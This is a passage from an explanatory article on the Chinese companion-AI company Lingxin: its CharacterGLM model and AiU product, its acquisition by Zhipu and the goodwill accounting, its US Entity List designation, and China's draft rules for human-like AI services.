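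An automatic judge can easily compare many models on the same questions, which the 2023 evaluation could not do. The researchers also suggest using the benchmark to improve role-playing models, but this is risky because a model tuned to score well with one judge will pick up flaws that the judge misses. GPT-4 was two years old by then, so beating it was a modest standard. A test of single answers also shows even less about how months of companionship affect a user.

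### AiU and the business partners

Lingxin used CharacterGLM in its own product, AiU, which was in closed testing at the time of the launch. Zheng describes AiU as a community where users create characters, chat with them and shape them over time, while the characters remember what each user likes. The company also said that the characters would keep learning from the outside world and develop in their own ways. AiU is similar in concept to AI Utopia, and its name could be an abbreviation, but Zheng calls it a new product, and the U stands for "you" in the company's slogan, "Ai by U, Ai for U, Ai with U". No user figures have come to light.

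The rest of the business was selling the model to other companies. Zheng's article names or describes three partners:

- 数字栩生, a maker of digital humans (animated figures that talk), combined CharacterGLM with its own interactive system to make its figures more emotionally responsive.
- iHuman (洪恩) worked with Lingxin on version 2.0 of its question-answering product, in which a character with a fixed personality talks to children and guides them towards accurate knowledge.
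- A video app, which the article does not name, recreated six characters from a popular drama and put them in a group chat. They could talk among themselves, and viewers could join in.

Nie Jingqi, iHuman's head of AI products, said the company's product went online in the first quarter of 2023, months before Lingxin announced the model it was supposedly based on. iHuman may have had an early version of the model, or the product may have started on an older model and switched later.

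The group chat went beyond the paper, in which Zhou and colleagues describe training only on two-speaker conversations and list interaction between characters as future work. The app may still have worked well, since a developer can have a model write one character's line at a time, but no published test covers it. Zheng gives no contract values or user numbers for any of the partners, and iHuman is the only one whose spokesperson appears in the article.

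### The "Echo" question

According to TechNode, Lingxin also began invitation-only testing of Echo, its joint model with the CoAI group, in August 2023. The company said Echo would offer users empathy and companionship. Neither Zheng's article nor the CharacterGLM paper mentions Echo.

Echo could be another name for CharacterGLM, which came from the same two organisations and had a similar purpose. But Lingxin launched CharacterGLM jointly with Zhipu, and TechNode does not credit Zhipu with any part in Echo, even though its article is about Zhipu buying Lingxin. The invitation-only testing fits AiU better, though AiU was a community for users and TechNode calls Echo a model. Echo may also have been a separate model that was never released to the public. The available evidence does not settle the question, but AiU, or the model running inside it, seems most likely because it is the only other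 Lingxin product known to have been in restricted testing that month.

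## The sale to Zhipu and the years as its subsidiary, 2023 to 2026

Zhipu bought Lingxin outright on 7 September 2023, a month after the two companies launched CharacterGLM. The date and price come from the accountants' report in Zhipu's prospectus of 30 December 2025 for its Hong Kong share sale. KPMG audited the accounts, so the sale is among the best-documented events in Lingxin's history.

Before the prospectus, the main public evidence of the acquisition was a 36Kr report published on 22 September 2023, two weeks after the deal. TechNode summarised the report in English. A search found neither the original 36Kr article nor a statement from either company.

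### The investors before the sale

According to TechNode, Zhipu invested in Lingxin twice before buying it, in the angel round of 2021 and the Pre-A round of 2023. SEE Fund led the Pre-A round, a small round that start-ups raise before their first large one. Neither round's size is public.

These investments had given Zhipu only 5.02% of the company by September 2023. Zhipu bought the other 94.98% through a series of agreements with what the prospectus calls "various equity holders". The prospectus does not name them, so it is unclear how much Huang, the other founders or SEE Fund received.

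### What Zhipu paid

Zhipu paid RMB73.0 million in cash, RMB3 million of it in 2024. To calculate goodwill, the accountants added the value of the shares Zhipu already owned, then subtracted the value of Lingxin's identifiable net assets. Goodwill covers the other things a buyer pays for, such as a trained team and the prospect of future business.

| Item | RMB million |
|---|---|
| Cash for 94.98% of the shares | 73.0 |
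| Value of the 5.02% Zhipu already held | 10.9 |
| Total acquisition price | 83.9 |
| Minus Lingxin's identifiable net assets | 44.5 |
| Goodwill | 39.4 |

Most of the identifiable assets were intangible, and the accounts classify them as patents worth RMB36.8 million. Lingxin's equipment was worth only RMB184,000. Zhipu's own patents had cost it RMB27.1 million, so the purchase more than doubled that item in its books. The RMB36.8 million is an estimate made for the acquisition, not necessarily a price anyone had offered for the patents alone. The accounts do not list the patents or show whether Tsinghua had ever owned any of them, so the question of a university licence remains open.

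The prospectus gives only a generic reason for the purchase, that it was part of a strategy to expand Zhipu's share of the Chinese AI market. Lingxin's revenue was too small to add much market share, so Zhipu more likely wanted Lingxin's patents, staff and experience with role-playing models.

### The "hundreds of millions" valuation

TechNode's summary includes a valuation of "hundreds of millions of yuan" at the time of the sale, from an unnamed industry insider. The prospectus contradicts this if the insider meant the price. Zhipu's cash payment implies a value for the whole company of

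73.0 / 0.9498 ≈ RMB77 million

The insider may have been thinking of an earlier valuation. Zhipu's existing 5.02% appears in the same accounts at RMB10.9 million, which implies a much higher value:

10.88 / 0.0502 ≈ RMB217 million

According to the prospectus, Zhipu valued its stakes in unlisted companies largely by the price of their latest funding round or by comparison with the market. The RMB217 million could therefore be close to Lingxin's valuation in the Pre-A round. If so, the other shareholders sold at a little over a third of that valuation within months of the round.

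The gap may have other explanations. Zhipu's shares may have carried special rights that made them more valuable. Some sellers may also have received Zhipu share awards on condition that they stayed as employees, which accountants normally treat as pay, not as part of the purchase price. No document shows that either happened. RMB73 million is the reliable figure for what Zhipu paid, and the insider's figure is at best what Lingxin had once been worth on paper.

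### Why Lingxin may have needed a buyer

Lingxin may have accepted a low price because it was short of money. Zhipu's management estimated that if it had owned Lingxin from 1 January 2023, the group's revenue for the year would have been RMB3.9 million higher and its loss RMB13.9 million larger. This implies that Lingxin was losing roughly RMB1.7 million a month before the sale. It had RMB8.9 million in the bank on the day Zhipu took over, enough for about five months at that rate.

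This calculation is rough because an accounting loss includes non-cash costs, but Lingxin would probably have needed new money by early 2024. Large technology companies were then investing in developers of general-purpose models. Caixin's *Alibaba and Tencent Join $340 Million Funding for AI Startup Zhipu* (2023) reported that Zhipu had raised 2.5 billion yuan that year from investors including Alibaba, Tencent, Ant Group and Xiaomi. The cash Zhipu paid for Lingxin was about 3% of that sum.

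The sale did not bring quick growth. Between 7 September and the end of 2023, Lingxin contributed RMB307,000 to Zhipu's revenue and RMB5.9 million to its loss. Zhipu's revenue for the full year was RMB124.5 million. The business partners named at the August launch were therefore paying very little.

### What Lingxin was worth to Zhipu afterwards

Goodwill stays on a company's books until the business it came from loses value. Each year the owner must compare the book value of that business, including the goodwill, with the amount recoverable from the business. If that amount is lower, the owner records a loss, called an impairment.

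Zhipu calculated the recoverable amount by forecasting Lingxin's cash flows and converting each one into today's money:

value in use = (cash in year 1) / (1 + r) + (cash in year 2) / (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the discount rate, which is higher for riskier businesses. The headroom is the amount by which this value exceeds the book value. Lingxin's headroom was RMB16.0 million at the end of 2023, RMB23.0 million at the end of 2024 and RMB18.0 million in June 2025. Because it was positive each time, Zhipu recorded no impairment and the goodwill stayed at RMB39.4 million.

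An independent valuer supplied reports for the test, but the forecasts came from budgets approved by Zhipu's management. Zhipu said the forecasts covered eight years rather than five because the business was still growing fast and the technology needed time to settle. Forecasts that far ahead depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, a hypothetical RMB10 million expected in year eight would be worth RMB3.3 million today at a discount rate of 15%, but RMB2.3 million at 20%.

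The test shows that Zhipu still expected Lingxin's business to make money in mid-2025, but not that it was already doing so. No separate sales figures for Lingxin after 2023 have come to light. The test also suggests that Zhipu had not entirely absorbed the company, because accountants apply it to the smallest group of assets whose income is largely independent of other assets.

### Ownership and the CoAI group's tests

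The purchase also affects how to read the CoAI group's research. Zhipu was already a shareholder in Lingxin when Huang's group ranked two versions of Zhipu's ChatGLM just behind ChatGPT in its April 2023 safety assessment. SafetyBench, which also tested a Zhipu model, came out in the month of the sale. By the time the CharacterGLM paper came out in November, Zhipu owned all of Lingxin.

None of this shows that the researchers favoured Zhipu, and SafetyBench's fixed answers left little room for favouritism. The CharacterGLM evaluation was more open to bias because it relied on annotators' opinions. It was in effect a company's test of its own product, and independent researchers would need to repeat it before the ranking deserved much weight.

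### The American Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US government placed Lingxin on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists Zhipu and nine related companies, including Lingxin, all on the grounds that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

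A supplier now needs a licence to send Lingxin anything covered by US export regulations, whether the goods are exported directly, shipped through another country or transferred within China. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse by default. For an AI company, the most important of these goods are the advanced chips used to train and run models. The listing does not prevent Lingxin from operating or selling its services in China.

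A committee of US government departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the rules. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", but the notice does not give those facts for any of the ten companies.

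Nothing in the notice links Lingxin's own products to the Chinese military. Report.az's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity list* described Lingxin at the time as a developer of AI companions. The United States most likely listed Lingxin because Zhipu owned it. If only Zhipu had been listed, a subsidiary could have tried to buy restricted chips for it.

One of the two addresses the notice lists for Lingxin is the seventh floor of Building 9, 1 Zhongguancun East Road, in Beijing's Haidian district. Zhipu's address is the tenth floor of the same building, a small sign of how close the two companies had become.

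In a WeChat reply reported in Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, because it already had the core technology it needed. Later results partly support the claim about its business. Revenue rose by 132% in 2025 to RMB724.3 million, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Zhipu issued under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. But the same announcement describes extensive work to make Zhipu's models run well on Chinese chips, and a shortage of computing power since February 2026, which it attributes to rising demand. Export controls could have made the shortage worse, though the announcement does not mention them in its account of the shortage.

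### Lingxin inside a listed company

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Cyberport, the technology park where Zhipu has its Hong Kong base, announced the listing in *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026). Zhipu raised about HK$4.3 billion, and its market value passed HK$52.8 billion. The cash it had paid for Lingxin, around HK$80 million at the prospectus's exchange rate, was about 0.15% of that value.

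The prospectus mentions Lingxin only in minor ways. The accountants' report lists it as wholly owned and describes its business as "provision of large model-related services", the same phrase it uses for most of Zhipu's other operating subsidiaries. Lingxin is absent from the prospectus's tables of company milestones and principal subsidiaries, although all the goodwill on Zhipu's balance sheet up to June 2025 came from buying it.

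The prospectus also lists a Shenzhen company with Lingxin in its name, registered on 6 August 2025. No known source describes what the company does. Zhipu may have been expanding the business or just setting up a local office under an existing name.

The business review in Zhipu's 2025 results concentrates on coding tools, software agents that carry out tasks, and models for large organisations. It does not mention Lingxin or companion chatbots. Zhipu divides its revenue into four lines, none of which lists role play or emotional support separately, so any income from Lingxin's technology is included in the broader totals. The largest line, general-purpose models for enterprises, brought in RMB365.7 million.

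Lingxin still belonged to Zhipu at the end of 2025, according to the prospectus. EMIS, a commercial business database, also lists it as a 100% subsidiary, but the page is undated and may repeat the prospectus. There is no known report of a sale or closure.

### The people after the sale

Huang kept his university post and continued to publish on role-playing models, including CharacterBench in 2025. He did not join Zhipu's board. Neither he nor Zhang Yijia, Lingxin's chief executive at the August 2023 launch, was among the nine current and proposed directors that Knowledge Atlas Technology named in a notice of 19 December 2025. Either could still have advised Zhipu or worked there in a less senior role.

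The CharacterGLM paper of November 2023 is the latest document found that connects Zhang Yijia with Lingxin. In its author list, at least some of the team still used the company's name two months after the sale. It is unknown how many stayed longer.

### The products after the sale

Lingxin's business fitted easily into Zhipu's. According to Huanqiu, before the sale Lingxin had supplied its role-playing characters to a video app through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's model. Zhipu sells access to its own models in the same way. Its developer platform has offered a role-playing model called CharGLM and an emotional-support model called Emohaa, so both of Lingxin's main lines of work continued after the sale, at least in name.

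An Emohaa model on Zhipu's platform would almost certainly use newer technology than the version tested in the 2022 trial, so the trial's results are weak evidence of whether it helps or harms users. No trial of the later version is known. Staff monitored users during the trial, but a company that buys access to a model builds its own app around it and is responsible for any such safety supervision.

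Zhipu's platform had more than 4 million registered users by March 2026, but the company does not report how many of them use CharGLM or Emohaa. The latest account found of AiU, Lingxin's own character community, is the August 2023 report of its launch. The community may have closed, changed its name or never opened to the public.

### China's draft rules for human-like AI

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft's term for such services, 拟人化, shares a root with Lingxin's "super-anthropomorphic" label, and products like AiU and Emohaa would fall within its scope. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, watch for signs of dependence and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed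 an intention to commit suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Emohaa's 2022 safeguard, which gave such users details of professional help, would not have met that standard. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions, and providers would need separate consent to train models on users' conversations. The draft would also bar services designed to replace social contact or encourage dependence, which is close to Huang's earlier concern. Any final rules may differ on these points.
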